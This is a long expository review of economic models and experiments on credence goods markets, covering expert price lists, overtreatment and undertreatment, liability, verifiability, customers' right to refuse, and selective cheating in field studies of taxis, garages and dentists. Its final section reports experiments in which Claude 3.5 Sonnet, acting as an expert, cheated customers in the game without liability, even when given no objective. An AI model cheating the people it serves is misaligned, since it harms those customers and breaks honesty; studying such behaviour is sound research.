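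The two offers cost the same when 105 + 80h = 145, so customers with h above 1/2 choose the flat one. These customers gain nothing, because the 145 plus the 5 for the visit equals the 150 that a working car is worth to them. The expert earns 45 from each of them, whatever their h.

Suppose she keeps the single list with its markup of 62.5 and adds the flat offer. The 22 per cent of customers who stayed at home now come (the model assumes that indifferent customers do), and her profit rises from 48.8 to 58.7. She can then earn more by raising the honest markup, because a customer who rejects the higher price now takes the flat offer instead of leaving. She loses only 17.5 on him, compared with 62.5 under the single list. She therefore raises the honest markup to 85, which gives the prices of 105 and 185 and a profit of ½ × 85 + ½ × 45 = 65.

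This result is Lemma 5. Every car now runs, but half the customers get no real diagnosis. On average, a quarter of these customers needed only the minor repair, so the expert overtreats 12.5 per cent of all customers. Each unneeded major repair wastes 80, an average of 10 per customer, so the total gain per customer is 75 instead of 85. Nobody lies, and the overtreated customers knew that the offer they chose came without advice.

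An offer of minor repairs only would attract the wrong customers. At a price of 100, for example, it would appeal to drivers with h below about 7 per cent, who run little risk that a minor repair will fail. They are the expert's best customers and already pay her a markup of 85, which the new offer would reduce to 80.

The total gain is 75, slightly more than the 73.2 under the single list. Serving the drivers who used to stay at home adds 9.8, but withdrawing honest advice from those with h between 1/2 and 0.78 subtracts 8.1. Customers' share of the gain falls from 24.4 to 10, and no customer is better off than under the single list.

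A small change could reverse the comparison. When h is spread evenly, the second list raises the total only if more than a sixth of the customers would go unserved under a single list. In the example, that means v is below about 158. When v is 185 or more, everybody is served under a single list, and adding a second only lowers the total. More generally, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2003) prove in *Price Discrimination in Markets for Experts' Services* that the second list is more likely to raise the total when repairs are worth little to customers and the two repairs differ a lot in cost.

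The same 2003 paper extends the result to more than two kinds of problem. The cheaper offer may then still include some of the advice. With three repairs, for example, an expert might distinguish a medium problem from a major one but never sell the smallest repair. If a single price list would leave some customers out, customers with low expected costs still get full and honest advice, while the others all get a car that runs but some get more work than they needed.

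### How different do customers have to be?

No real market has perfectly homogeneous customers, so if even the slightest difference between customers led to overtreatment, Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result would not apply to any real market.

It is more robust than that, at least in the example. Lemma 5 allows h to be as high as 1. A driver with h = 1 needs the major repair anyway, so moving him to the flat offer wastes nothing and costs the expert nothing. Suppose instead that h ranges evenly from 1/3 to 2/3. The customers at the top still have a 1 in 3 chance of a minor problem, so each one who moves to the flat offer costs the expert a third of 80, or 26.7. If she raises the honest markup by 1, about one customer in 27 moves, and her gain from those who stay just balances her loss on those who move.

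With any narrower range, she keeps everybody on one honest price list, and all customers get the right repair. Neither article works out this case, but the same trade-off determines the outcome. So homogeneity doesn't have to hold exactly. The damage comes from customers who value a diagnosis very little, and from the expert's wish to charge the others more.

### Customers who value the repair differently

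Drivers can also differ in how much they need a working car. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2024) shows that an expert with market power overtreats some customers if customers differ mainly in their expected cost of repair, and undertreats some if they differ mainly in how much they value a repair.

If every customer again has h = 1/2 and v is spread evenly from 110 to 190, the gain from an honest repair, v − 65, again lies between 45 and 125. The results for the single price list therefore still hold, including the markup of 62.5 and the 22 per cent of drivers who stay at home, but those drivers are now the ones with the lowest v.

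A seller can sort these customers by offering a minor repair without a diagnosis, but not by offering a major repair without one. Skipping the diagnosis before a major repair is equally bad for everyone, because a diagnosis would spare each customer an unneeded major repair half the time. A minor repair without a diagnosis leaves the car broken half the time, so a driver loses 95 on average if his car is worth 190 to him, but only 55 if it is worth 110. The drivers who value their cars less will therefore accept that offer.

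In the example, the expert earns the most by keeping the honest prices at 82.5 and 162.5 and also offering a minor repair for 55, whatever the problem. Drivers with v above 135 choose honest advice. Those between 120 and 135 buy the minor repair without knowing whether it will fix their problem, and those below 120 don't visit the expert. About 9 per cent of all customers pay for a repair that doesn't work.

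| | Honest advice | No real diagnosis | Stay at home | Total gain | Expert's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest list (either kind of difference) | 78% | none | 22% | 73.2 | 48.8 | 24.4 |
| Two lists, customers differ in h | 50% | 50%, major repair | none | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Two lists, customers differ in v | 69% | 19%, minor repair | 12% | 74.3 | 49.5 | 24.8 |

With these numbers, the second list in the bottom row hurts nobody, because the honest prices have not moved. Other numbers can give a different result. In the 2014 working-paper version of their article, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov give an example in which a single list serves every customer. Adding a second list moves 5 per cent of them to a product that may fail them and brings in no new customers, so the total falls.

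Undertreatment doesn't always pay, either. Minor repairs alone give a driver a 50% chance of a working car, at a cost of 25 including the visit. Raising that chance to 100% costs another 40 on average. Selling minor repairs alone makes sense only because the first 50% costs less than the second, which would no longer be true if a visit cost more than 20.

A liability rule, the usual remedy for undertreatment, lowers the total here from 74.3 to 73.2, because it forbids the offer of minor repairs for all and so sends the expert back to a single list. Dulleck and colleagues point out that such a rule can reduce the total gain by leaving fewer customers served. But when customers differ in h, liability removes the problem. The constant price of 145 works whatever a customer's h is, so they all come and the total is 85, though the expert keeps all of it. Differences in h therefore threaten the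 equal-markup half of the standard result but not the constant-price half.

Dulleck and colleagues illustrate their model with the computer industry. In the 1980s IBM sold large systems through trained staff, who advised clients on what they needed, and low-powered machines through warehouses such as Computerland. By the time of the working paper, Dell was selling business customers high-capacity machines over the internet without advice, while a separate part of the company designed systems for large clients. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to a change in the customers, who at first differed mainly in what they gained from a computer and later mainly in how much computing they needed. This explanation fits the model, but they measure neither kind of difference, and cheap computers would have become more powerful over those decades whether or not the model is right. They think it is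 "probably impossible" to find an industry that matches the model exactly.

Customers who differ in both respects are much harder to analyse. Dulleck and colleagues have no general solution, but they prove that an expert who posts a limited number of lists always gives some customers honest advice. In a numerical example with four kinds of customer, the expert earns 1.3 per customer with a single honest list. She earns 1.44 with three lists (one honest, one that overtreats and one that undertreats), leaving out the fourth kind of customer. Her earnings rise to 1.47 if the undertreating offer becomes a lottery in which the customer gets honest service about a third of the time.

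### Market power and promises

Competition removes both distortions, because experts who sell every repair at cost gain nothing by sorting customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's Proposition 2 therefore attributes the distortions, customers who stay away and customers who get the wrong repair, to differences between customers combined with market power. They stress that market power can arise even with many sellers, through full order books, loyal customers, long journeys or collusion.

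Hugh Richardson's *The Credence Good Problem and the Organization of Health Care Markets* (1999) looks like a counterexample. In his model, every treated customer gets the major treatment, whatever the diagnosis. One would expect undertreatment, if anything, because his customers differ in how much they value a successful treatment and can verify what they received.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer attribute the difference to the fact that Richardson's experts can commit in advance only to the price of the basic treatment, and set the price of an upgrade after the diagnosis. Suppose a driver has a 60 per cent chance of a major problem. Even if he learns nothing from the expert's recommendation, he will pay up to 90 extra for the major repair, because the minor one would leave him without a car 60 per cent of the time. The upgrade costs the expert 80, so she recommends it to everybody. Equal markups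 can't keep her honest, because she hasn't committed to the upgrade price. The overtreatment Richardson finds therefore comes from this lack of commitment, not from sorting.

Lemma 5 also depends on a promise, here the customer's promise to accept the repair. On the honest list, a driver with a major problem again owes 185 for a repair worth 150, and he would refuse if he could. The single list of Lemma 4 has the same flaw, since its price of 162.5 is also above 150. The 2003 paper assumes commitment. In the 2014 working paper, customers may refuse, but visits are so expensive that they never want to, because customers who spend a lot on a visit will come only if the repair itself is cheaper. For this to hold for the two lists in the example, a visit would have to cost at least 40 instead of 5.

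The two lists also give this driver a cheaper option, because the garage that would charge him 185 sells the same repair for 145 to people who didn't ask for advice. Dulleck and colleagues find the same problem when they replace the single expert with a manufacturer who supplies both specialist shops and discounters. If the price difference is greater than the cost of another visit, customers learn from the specialist that they need the expensive product and then buy it from the discounter. The manufacturer has to cut the specialist's price to stop them.

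## What happens when customers can refuse the only expert?

A driver asked to pay 185 for a repair worth 150 to him would rather refuse. With only one garage in town, refusing means going home with a broken car. Even so, the option to refuse limits what the expert can charge and sometimes changes what she recommends. In the first case, customers are again alike, and they can verify which repair they received but have no protection against an insufficient one.

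### A price the customer won't pay

The single expert's honest prices, 105 and 185, average 145. With the 5 for the visit, that comes to the 150 that a working car is worth. The major repair is priced 40 above the average because it costs her 40 more than the average repair. Its price is therefore above 150 whenever a visit costs less than 40, or in general when

d < (1 − h)(c2 − c1).

If a visit cost 45, she would charge 65 and 145, and nobody would refuse.

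Below the limit, the price list fails because customers refuse the major repair at 185. The expert then earns nothing by honestly diagnosing a major problem, so she would rather tell everybody that the problem is minor and charge 105. A customer who expects this knows that 105 buys him only an even chance of a working car. That chance is worth 75 to him, so he stays at home.

To sell both repairs, the expert can charge at most 150 for the major one. With equal markups, she then earns 50 on each repair and charges 70 for the minor one. Every customer who comes gets the right repair, and the total gain is still 85, but the expert now earns 50 of it and the customer keeps 35.

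This makes a dishonest alternative more attractive than it was under commitment. Selling everybody a minor repair, whatever she finds, still earns her at most 50, and 50 is now also what she earns from the honest list. The example happens to lie exactly on the border. The honest list earns her more only if

h × v > c2 − c1 − d,

and here both sides equal 75. If a working car were worth 140, the best honest list would earn her 40 and minor repairs alone would earn her 45. Half the cars would stay broken, and the total gain would be 45 instead of the 75 that the same expert would produce with committed customers.

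This conflicts with Lemma 8, where Dulleck and Kerschbamer drop the commitment assumption for customers who can verify repairs. The conflict doesn't affect the lemma's claim about competing experts, but its claim about a single expert can't be right when visits are cheap, because it carries over the equilibrium with the price of 185. The article omits the proof on the grounds that it is similar to the one for committed customers. A footnote argues that customers won't walk away from a single expert because her "uniform price" never exceeds v, but that price is the 145 she charges under liability. The footnote attributes the uniform price to Lemma 1, the result about equal markups, apparently the same slip as in the discussion of second opinions.

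A higher diagnosis fee would solve the expert's problem. If she added 35 to the fee, she could keep the honest prices of 70 and 150 and still earn the full 85, because a customer pays the fee before he has anything to refuse. Dulleck and Kerschbamer rule this out by fixing the fee at the cost of the diagnosis, as most of the literature did at the time.

### Why verifiable repairs don't rule out fraud

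Fong, Liu and Wright (2014), in *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets*, study the same situation, with one expert, verifiable repairs, no liability and customers who may refuse. They find that equilibria with fraudulent recommendations exist for all costs, values and probabilities. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Information transmission in monopolistic credence goods markets*, extend this game to any number of problems and fully solve the case with two, which shows where the fraud comes from.

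In their solution, fixing a major problem is worth more than fixing a minor one, even after subtracting the cost of the repair. Suppose fixing a minor problem is worth 60 to the customer, while fixing a major one is still worth 150. The repairs cost 20 and 100 as before, each problem is equally likely, and visits are free. Honest treatment then produces a gain of 40 from a minor problem and 50 from a major one, or 45 on average. With a committed customer, the expert could charge 65 and 145 and keep the entire gain, but a customer who can refuse would not pay 65 for a repair worth 60.

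She can therefore earn at most 40 on a minor repair. She can't earn more than that on average by recommending a major one, either. If she did, she would recommend it to everybody, the recommendation would tell customers nothing, and they would pay only 105 for a repair that costs her 100. So both recommendations must earn her the same 40. With the minor repair at 60, she can arrange this in several ways:

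| Price of the major repair | Minor problems she calls major | Major recommendations that customers accept | Expert's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | none | all | 40 | 5 |
| 140 | 1 in 8 | all | 40 | 0 |
| 145 | 1 in 17 | 8 in 9 | 40 | 0 |
| 150 | none | 4 in 5 | 40 | 0 |

The expert earns the same in every row, so she has no reason to prefer the honest and efficient outcome at the top. Since she can't capture the last 5, it makes no difference to her whether customers keep it or unneeded major repairs and untreated problems use it up.

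The premise that an indifferent expert acts honestly removes the second row, but not the third. Suppose customers fully trusted an expert who charges 145. They would accept every major repair, because it would be worth 150 to them. She would then earn 45 by lying and 40 by telling the truth, so she would lie. In the equilibrium at this price, she lies just often enough that customers are indifferent between accepting and refusing, and they refuse just often enough that lying earns her no more than honesty.

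The honest equilibrium disappears when more than 8 in 9 customers have a major problem, because the expert then earns most by recommending the major repair to everybody. If 95 per cent have one, for example, the other 5 per cent get a major repair they don't need. Customers who learn nothing from her will pay 145.5, so she earns 45.5 per customer instead of 40.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer say in a footnote that giving the two problems different values would add notation "without changing any of the results". That is true of their main result, because a committed customer decides whether to come based only on the average price and the average value. But a customer who can refuse a repair compares its price with what it is worth to him, so each price has its own ceiling.

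Fong and colleagues describe it as received wisdom that the market is efficient when customers can verify repairs and inefficient when the expert is merely liable, but they find the reverse for some values. In the case with 95 per cent major problems, for example, a liable expert whose repairs customers can't verify would charge the same 145.5 for any repair, but she would do the minor repair wherever it is enough. Her average cost would be 96 instead of 100, and the total gain would be 49.5 instead of 45.5.

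They also find that the presence of some honest experts may lead the others to cheat more. The second row of the table suggests one way this could happen. Customers tolerate false recommendations in up to 1 minor case out of 8, on average across experts. If half of all experts are always honest and customers can't tell which, the other half can lie in up to 1 minor case out of 4 before customers start to refuse.

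Hu and Lei show that the expert earns the same profit whether customers can choose any repair on the price list or can only accept or refuse the one that the expert recommends. Drivers often have the wider choice, since they can ask for the cheaper job. But at the prices in the table, a driver who hears "major" is at least 8/9 certain that the minor repair would fail, so the right to buy it for 60 is worth nothing to him.

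### One price for any repair, and when it fails

Liability solves the refusal problem in the running example. If the expert is liable but customers can't verify her repairs, she can keep her constant price of 145. The customer has already spent 5 on the visit when he hears the diagnosis, so he compares 145 with 150 and accepts. The expert doesn't want to turn anyone away either, so this price works without commitment from either side.

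If customers can also verify repairs, the expert can choose from a slightly wider range of price lists. Any list that averages 145, such as 140 and 150, works as long as neither price is above 150 and the major repair doesn't carry the higher markup. Lists such as 105 and 185, which committed customers would have accepted, no longer work.

The constant price fails when a major repair is barely worth doing. *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?* (Fong 2005) studies this setting, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer translate its results into their own model. Suppose a working car is worth only 104. After allowing for the visit, a customer will pay at most 99 for an unspecified repair, but a major repair costs the expert 100. This wouldn't matter if she had to treat everyone she examined, because she would lose 1 on each major repair and make 79 on each minor one. But Fong's expert may turn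 customers away after the diagnosis, so she would send home everybody with a major problem at a price of 99, and nobody would come at 100 or more.

She therefore needs two prices, and with two prices she has a motive to lie. If customers always accepted the major repair, she would claim a major problem every time. If they never accepted it, she would have no reason to post its price. The solution lies in between. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version, she charges v − d/(1 − h) for the minor repair and v for the major one, which are 94 and 104 here. Customers always accept the minor repair, and they accept the major one with probability

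(p1 − c1)/(p2 − c1) = 74/84,

or about 88 per cent.

At these prices, a customer gains 10 if the problem is minor and nothing if it is major, which on average just covers the cost of the visit. When the expert finds a minor problem, she can earn 74 by saying so. If she claims it is major, she earns 84 when the customer accepts, which happens 74 times out of 84, so the lie also earns her 74 on average. She has nothing to gain from lying and tells the truth. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this Fong's "no-cheating result".

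This honesty leaves about 6 per cent of all customers with an untreated major problem that the expert diagnosed correctly and offered to fix. Refusing doesn't hurt these customers, because at a price of 104 they gain nothing from the repair. The loss is only 4 per untreated customer, or about 0.24 averaged over all customers. The expert earns 38.8 per customer, compared with 39 if she were bound to treat everyone.

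The loss isn't always this small. *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability* (Li, Ouyang and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which an untreated minor problem costs the customer 1 and an untreated major one costs him 5. The minor repair costs the expert nothing and the major one costs her 3. Four customers in ten have the major problem, so an uninformed customer would pay at most 2.6 for any repair. That is less than the major repair costs her, which again rules out a constant price. The expert charges 1 and 5 and is honest, but customers accept only 20 per cent of major repairs, so 80 per cent of major problems stay untreated. Most customers have to refuse because a successful lie would raise the expert's profit from 1 to 5. In the example based on Fong's model, a lie raised it only from 74 to 84, so a few refusals were enough to deter lying.

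If customers can also verify the repair, an expert who claims a major problem has to carry out the major repair. A lie at the price of 5 then earns her 2 instead of 5, and customers can accept half of all major repairs without tempting her to lie. If she lowers the price to 4, both repairs earn her 1, and customers can accept every time. Her profit is 1 per customer at both prices and at every price in between, where she sometimes overtreats, so the market could settle on any of them. Li and colleagues prove that the total gain is higher in all of these equilibria than under liability alone. In the example, it is 0.76 per customer under liability alone and between 1 and 1.4 with verifiability added. They reach the same conclusion for customers who can't tell whether the expert's costs are high or low, although no fully efficient equilibrium then exists.

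Refusals can also help an expert build a reputation. Fong, Liu and Meng (2022), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, consider a market in which only the severe problem is worth fixing and customers expect to lose little by doing nothing. An expert who meets customers only once can't sell them anything. If she stays in business over many periods, trade becomes possible, because a problem's severity shows when a customer refuses treatment, and this makes it possible to monitor the expert's honesty.

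### Which customers does she cheat?

An expert often knows something about her customer. A mechanic who sees a van full of tools can guess that its owner loses money every day it is off the road. In the earlier discussion of customers who differ, the expert couldn't tell them apart, so she sorted them by offering several price lists. Here she can tell them apart but can post only one list for everybody. Fong argues that cheating then takes the place of price discrimination, because the expert lies more to the customers she would otherwise charge more.

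For this to work, an untreated major problem must hurt the customer more than an untreated minor one. If fixing either were worth the same to him, he would value the repair equally even if the diagnosis was false, and the risk of a lie wouldn't make him more likely to refuse. So let a minor repair again be worth 60 to every customer, and let a major one be worth 130 to some and 110 to the rest. Each problem is equally likely, visits are free, and the expert is liable but customers can't verify repairs. Before the diagnosis, no customer would pay more than 95 for an unspecified repair, so the expert can't use a constant price.

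Suppose the expert charges 60 and 110. As in the no-cheating result, she is honest with customers who value the major repair at 110, and they accept it 4 times out of 9. A customer who values it at 130 would always accept if she were always honest with him, and she would then lie to him every time. In equilibrium, when his problem is minor, she tells him it is major 2 times out of 5. This lowers the expected value of the repair to him to exactly 110, and he too accepts 4 times out of 9.

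Neither the high-value customer nor the expert ends up with the benefit of the low price. She earns 22.2 from him on average, the same as from everybody else. The benefit is lost because he refuses 5 in 9 recommendations of the major repair, whether true or false, which leaves 22 per cent of his minor problems untreated. If she could post a separate price list for him, with the major repair at 130, she would be honest and earn 25.5. Cheating is therefore her only substitute for price discrimination, and it is a poor one in this example.

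The expert's choice of price list depends on the mix of customers. If more than about 41 per cent of them value the major repair at 130, she earns more by charging 130 for it. She is then honest with everybody, and customers who value the repair at 110 always refuse it. Selective cheating therefore occurs only where the customers with the most to lose are a minority.

Fong finds that experts target customers who are expensive to serve as well as those who value the service highly. He adds that customers who fear being singled out may hold back information that would help the expert do a better job. The owner of the van, for instance, might not mention how far he drives each day or what he carries, although both could matter for the repair.

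### Customers who know more than others

Consumer websites advise drivers to look up the symptoms before visiting a garage, on the theory that mechanics cheat people who seem ignorant. Hyndman and Ozerturk (2008), in *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services*, test this advice in a model built on Fong's. Some customers know what a major repair would be worth to them and others don't, perhaps because they can't judge how long the car would last afterwards. The expert can tell which customers know, and she learns from her diagnosis what the repair is worth to each of them.

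In the example, let one customer in four have the high value of 130. A customer who doesn't know his own value goes by the average, which is 115. If nobody knows, the expert charges 115 for a major repair, customers accept 42 per cent of the time, and she is honest. This is the no-cheating result again. Hyndman and Ozerturk's formulas give the following outcomes as more customers become informed:

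| Informed customers | Price of the major repair | Lies to informed high-value customers | Lies to uninformed customers | Lies to informed low-value customers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 115 | – | none | – | 23.2 |
| 20% | 115 | 3 in 11 | none | none | 22.7 |
| 60% | 110 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 10 | none | 22.2 |

(The lies are shares of minor problems that the expert calls major.)

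The usual advice is wrong in this model. The expert never cheats only the uninformed, and her most frequent victims are customers who know that the repair is worth a lot to them. A price of 115 is a bargain for them, so they tolerate some lying before they refuse. The expert always tells the truth to customers who know that the repair is worth only 110 to them, but in the middle row this doesn't help them, because they can't accept a price of 115. Hyndman and Ozerturk report much the same pattern when the expert can't tell who is informed.

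Uninformed customers start to suffer once enough other customers know that the repair is worth little to them. In the example, this happens when about 40 per cent of customers are informed. Too many people now refuse at 115, so the expert cuts the price to 110 to win them back. An uninformed customer expects the repair to be worth 115, so it is now a small bargain for him, and the expert begins to lie to him as well. If instead nearly all customers are informed and most of them have the high value, the expert raises the price to 130. She then lies to nobody, but an uninformed customer with a major problem always refuses the repair.

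These customers' expected gain does not fall, however, because it was already zero. The minor repair costs exactly what it is worth, and the major one costs at least what a customer expects it to be worth when he hears the recommendation. The expert takes the entire gain from trade in every row of the table, so she bears the whole loss when that gain shrinks. Hyndman and Ozerturk prove that the gain is smaller in every outcome with some informed customers than in the one where nobody knows his own value. The result could be different in a market that left customers a share of the gain, but their model has only one expert.

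Looking up symptoms tells a driver how likely the fault is to be serious, not what the repair is worth to him. Hyndman and Ozerturk examine this case separately, assuming that all customers value a major repair equally and that some receive an imperfect signal of what is wrong. Pessimistic customers might seem easier to exploit, because they will accept a major repair even if the expert lies more often. If the repair is worth 115 and she charges 110, a customer who thinks a major problem is as likely as not will accept it if she lies in up to 1 out of 10 minor cases. A customer who is 90 per cent sure that his problem is major will accept it if she lies in up to 9 out of 10.

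But she has no reason to charge 110. Cutting the price from 115 to 110 would raise the share of major repairs that customers accept from 42 to only 44 per cent, while her profit on each would fall from 15 to 10. She therefore charges the full 115, and at that price even a pessimist refuses if he suspects any lying. So she tells everyone the truth, whether or not she knows what they have read. In this model, a driver who has looked up his symptoms is no safer from fraud than one who hasn't, because the expert is honest with both.

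## What do experiments and field studies show?

In the models, a customer refuses a repair only if it costs more than it is worth to him. People also refuse prices that seem unfair, and *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) tested how this affects an expert's honesty. In the experiment, 220 students at ESSEC, a French business school, traded for 24 rounds, half as experts and half as customers, in new random pairs each round.

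A solved problem was worth 100 points (10 euros) to the customer. One problem in three was severe. The basic treatment cost the expert nothing but fixed only mild problems, while the multipurpose treatment cost her 40 points and fixed both kinds. She saw a diagnosis, recommended a treatment, named a price and chose which treatment to provide. The customer saw only the recommendation and the price. If he refused, both earned nothing. An expert who gave the basic treatment to someone with a severe problem lost 5 euros, which in effect made her liable.

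According to the standard theory, the right to refuse shouldn't matter here. Even the multipurpose treatment costs only 40, so the expert can charge a constant price of almost 100. A customer who cares only about his own money will accept that price, and the expert has no reason to lie.

The students behaved differently:

| What the expert did | Share of cases diagnosed as mild | Average price | Her profit if he accepts |
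|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended and provided the basic treatment | 28–33% | 43 | 43 |
| Claimed a severe problem, provided the basic treatment | 61–63% | 64 | 64 |
| Claimed a severe problem, provided the multipurpose treatment | 3–8% | 64 | 24 |
| Reported a severe problem truthfully and treated it | – | 70 | 30 |

About 6 per cent of the experts never lied, and three-quarters lied in at least half of the cases they had diagnosed as mild.

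### Why lying paid

Vranceanu and colleagues explain the difference in prices by assuming that customers dislike earning less than the expert. Let η measure this dislike, and let E be what the customer thinks the treatment costs her. The highest price he accepts is then

p = [(1 + η)v + ηE] / (1 + 2η).

The article prints (1 − η)v + ηE, which doesn't follow from its utility function, but the error doesn't change the direction of its predictions. With η = 0.4, the customer will pay up to 78 for a treatment he thinks costs the expert nothing, and up to 87 for one he thinks costs her 40. An expert who claims a severe problem can charge more because her costs seem higher. If the customer suspects half of such claims are false, his limit falls to 82.

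The actual prices were lower than this and look more like an even split of the gain. The median honest price for the basic treatment was 50, which leaves 50 for each side. The average price for a problem that the expert truthfully called severe was 70, which leaves 30 for each. A lie at 64 looks generous, because a customer who believes it thinks that he is getting 36 and the expert 24, when she is actually getting 64.

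Customers refused about one offer in five, and high prices more often than low ones, so the right to refuse held prices down. But it did little to deter lying. In Fong's no-cheating result, customers keep the expert honest by refusing the expensive recommendation more often than the cheap one. At ESSEC, they refused both about equally often, 22 and 21 per cent of the time. At the average prices in the table, they would have had to refuse almost half of the expensive recommendations to make lying no more profitable than honesty.

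At any given price near the average, customers were more willing to accept if the expert said the problem was severe. The article's regression implies that an expert who said this could charge about 14 points more without losing customers.

This shows that customers who can refuse don't necessarily do so in the pattern that would keep an expert honest. It isn't a strict test of Fong's result, which applies when an uninformed customer would pay less than the cost of the major repair. Here he would have paid up to 100 for a treatment that cost 40.

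The experiment also varied the accuracy of the diagnosis. Depending on the group, none, 5 per cent or 20 per cent of mild problems looked severe to the expert. In the model, experts lie more when errors are more common, because more claims of a severe problem then actually lead to the expensive treatment, which supports a higher price. But experts in the experiment lied in about 68 per cent of mild cases with or without errors. Prices were 10 to 15 points lower in the group with the most errors than in the group with none. Even the price of the basic treatment was lower, although an expert who honestly recommends it can't have made a mistake. Vranceanu and colleagues suggest that the errors made customers distrust experts in general.

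All the customers in this experiment could refuse treatment, so it can't show the effect of the right to refuse. The human part of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* offers a rough comparison. Its liable experts posted prices in advance and its customers had to accept the treatment, yet only 15 to 20 per cent of experts overcharged. The participants were Americans recruited online, and they met each group of partners only once, so the difference in overcharging between the two experiments could have several causes. Still, the result suggests that commitment by customers needn't lead to more lying.

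### Other sellers nearby

A customer can refuse more easily if another expert is close by. In the models, this corresponds to a lower cost of a visit, d. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe two field studies that counted a seller's nearby competitors and reached conflicting results. Rasch and Waibel (2018) analysed the German Automobile Association's undercover visits to garages and found less fraud where more garages were within 10 kilometres. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) found that the number of other dentists within 500 metres made no difference to how often Swiss dentists recommended unneeded treatment.

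Neither result is strong evidence about second opinions, because a seller with many neighbours also faces more price competition and may worry more about her reputation. A direct test has to let customers consult a second expert, as Mimra, Rasch and Waibel did in a 2016 laboratory experiment on overtreatment.

In the laboratory experiment of Dulleck and colleagues, customers had to accept the treatment once they had chosen an expert. Letting them choose among several experts before the diagnosis lowered prices and increased trade. But where experts were not liable and customers couldn't verify the treatment, undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 per cent. Experts competed on the posted price, which customers could see, rather than on the quality of the treatment.

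### Which customers sellers cheat

Most field experiments send testers to real sellers and vary what the testers say or how they appear. This design suits the study of selective cheating, but it can't show whether experts sort customers by offering several price lists, which experts need only when they can't tell customers apart. The results below come from Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's survey unless another source is named.

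Balafoutas, Beck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) had research assistants take 348 taxi rides in Athens and varied how much the passengers seemed to know. Some posed as locals, some said in Greek that they didn't know the city, and others said the same in English. Drivers took both groups of strangers on detours about twice as long as those of the locals. But overcharging depended on whether passengers seemed to know the tariff system, and rose from 6 to 22 per cent when they didn't.

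The Athens drivers cheated selectively, but on a different basis from the experts in Fong's model and in Hyndman and Ozerturk's. Those experts pick out customers who value the service highly, whereas the Athens passengers differed in what they could check. A Greek from another city doesn't know which route he needs, so the driver can overtreat him, but he can probably spot a false surcharge. A foreigner doesn't know the route and can't verify the surcharge either. The results match the theory's distinction between overtreatment and overcharging, with verifiability varying from one passenger to the next.

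Two later studies come closer to Fong's idea. In a second Athens experiment, some passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare. Drivers overcharged 37 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent of the others. In Austria, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers to repair shops. The average bill was about 70 euros, but it was more than 80 per cent higher when the customer said that his insurance would pay. Much of the increase came from unneeded parts and charges for time the shop hadn't worked. In a survey, repair shops said such bills arise because insured customers care less about costs. A customer who spends someone else's money will accept a higher price, much as if he valued the repair more.

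In the dentist study, one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, appearing to have a high social status at some visits and a low one at others. Fifty of the dentists (27.8 per cent) recommended treatment anyway, and they did so significantly more often when his status seemed low. If a low status suggests that he can't pay much, this result is the opposite of what Fong's model predicts. Dentists may instead have expected a low-status patient to know less or to question them less, but the result doesn't show which. Price lists don't explain the difference either, since the dentists could see the patient's apparent status.

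In the field experiment on computer repairs and online information that Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter published in 2023, customers differed in what they claimed to know about the fault. In an earlier version, which the survey describes, some undercover customers offered no opinion, some named the correct fault and some named a wrong one. Customers who were right paid the same as those who said nothing, while those who were wrong paid twice as much. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* similarly reports that, in the published version, self-diagnosis didn't help customers but online ratings did.

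In Hyndman and Ozerturk's model, what customers have read about their symptoms makes no difference if they all value a major repair equally. If some value it more than others, the expert lies most to high-value customers whose information points to a major problem and least to those whose information points to a minor one. A wrong diagnosis can therefore do harm in the model if it makes the problem look serious. The repair shops may also have concluded that a customer with a wrong diagnosis couldn't check their work, which would be selective cheating of the kind seen in Athens. Or they may have sold him the repair he seemed to expect. Because online programs that diagnose computers are often wrong, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer advise customers to keep quiet unless they are certain of the diagnosis.

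Financial advisers also give some clients better advice than others. Anagol and colleagues (2017) sent testers to life insurance agents in India, who gave better advice to those who seemed to know more about insurance. Bucher-Koenen and Koenen (2015) found in German household data that women and people without higher education received worse financial advice. They argue that a client who knows more can refuse the advice and find a good investment without help, so an adviser has to offer her something better to keep her. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit advisers who expect some clients not to notice bad advice.

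Henry Schneider (2012) varied the prospect of repeat business by having undercover drivers tell mechanics either that they were new in town and looking for a regular garage or that they were about to move away. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on this share, but it lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37 per cent. The garages seem to have tried to attract the newcomers by lowering the part of the bill that customers could judge.

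None of these field studies varied the customer's real chance of a major problem, the h of the homogeneity assumption, but a laboratory experiment by Schneider and colleagues (2016) did. Some customers received an imperfect signal of how serious their problem was, and experts who could see the signal lied more to high-risk customers. This is the selective cheating that Hyndman and Ozerturk predict among customers who value a repair highly. Experts and low-risk customers gained from the information, while high-risk customers lost.

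### Language models as experts and customers

In two recent experiments, language models play the laboratory game of Dulleck and colleagues. Four experts post prices, and four customers each choose an expert or stay out. A solved problem is worth 10, the treatments cost 2 and 6, half the problems are big, and staying out pays 1.6. All customers have the same h and v, and a customer who has chosen an expert must accept what she does. The experiments therefore measure how language models set prices, cheat and trust, but they don't test either the homogeneity or the commitment assumption.

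In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both the experts and the customers in 40 one-round markets for each set of rules and instructions. Customers never chose an expert without liability and always did with it. Without liability, Claude set prices too high for a customer who expected the worst. It also cheated, both when given no objective and when told to maximise its own payoff.

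Human customers were more trusting of Claude, but they trusted human experts more. When experts could cheat freely, 66 per cent of customers chose a human expert, but only 44 to 50 per cent chose Claude. Under liability, the share was about 78 per cent for both.

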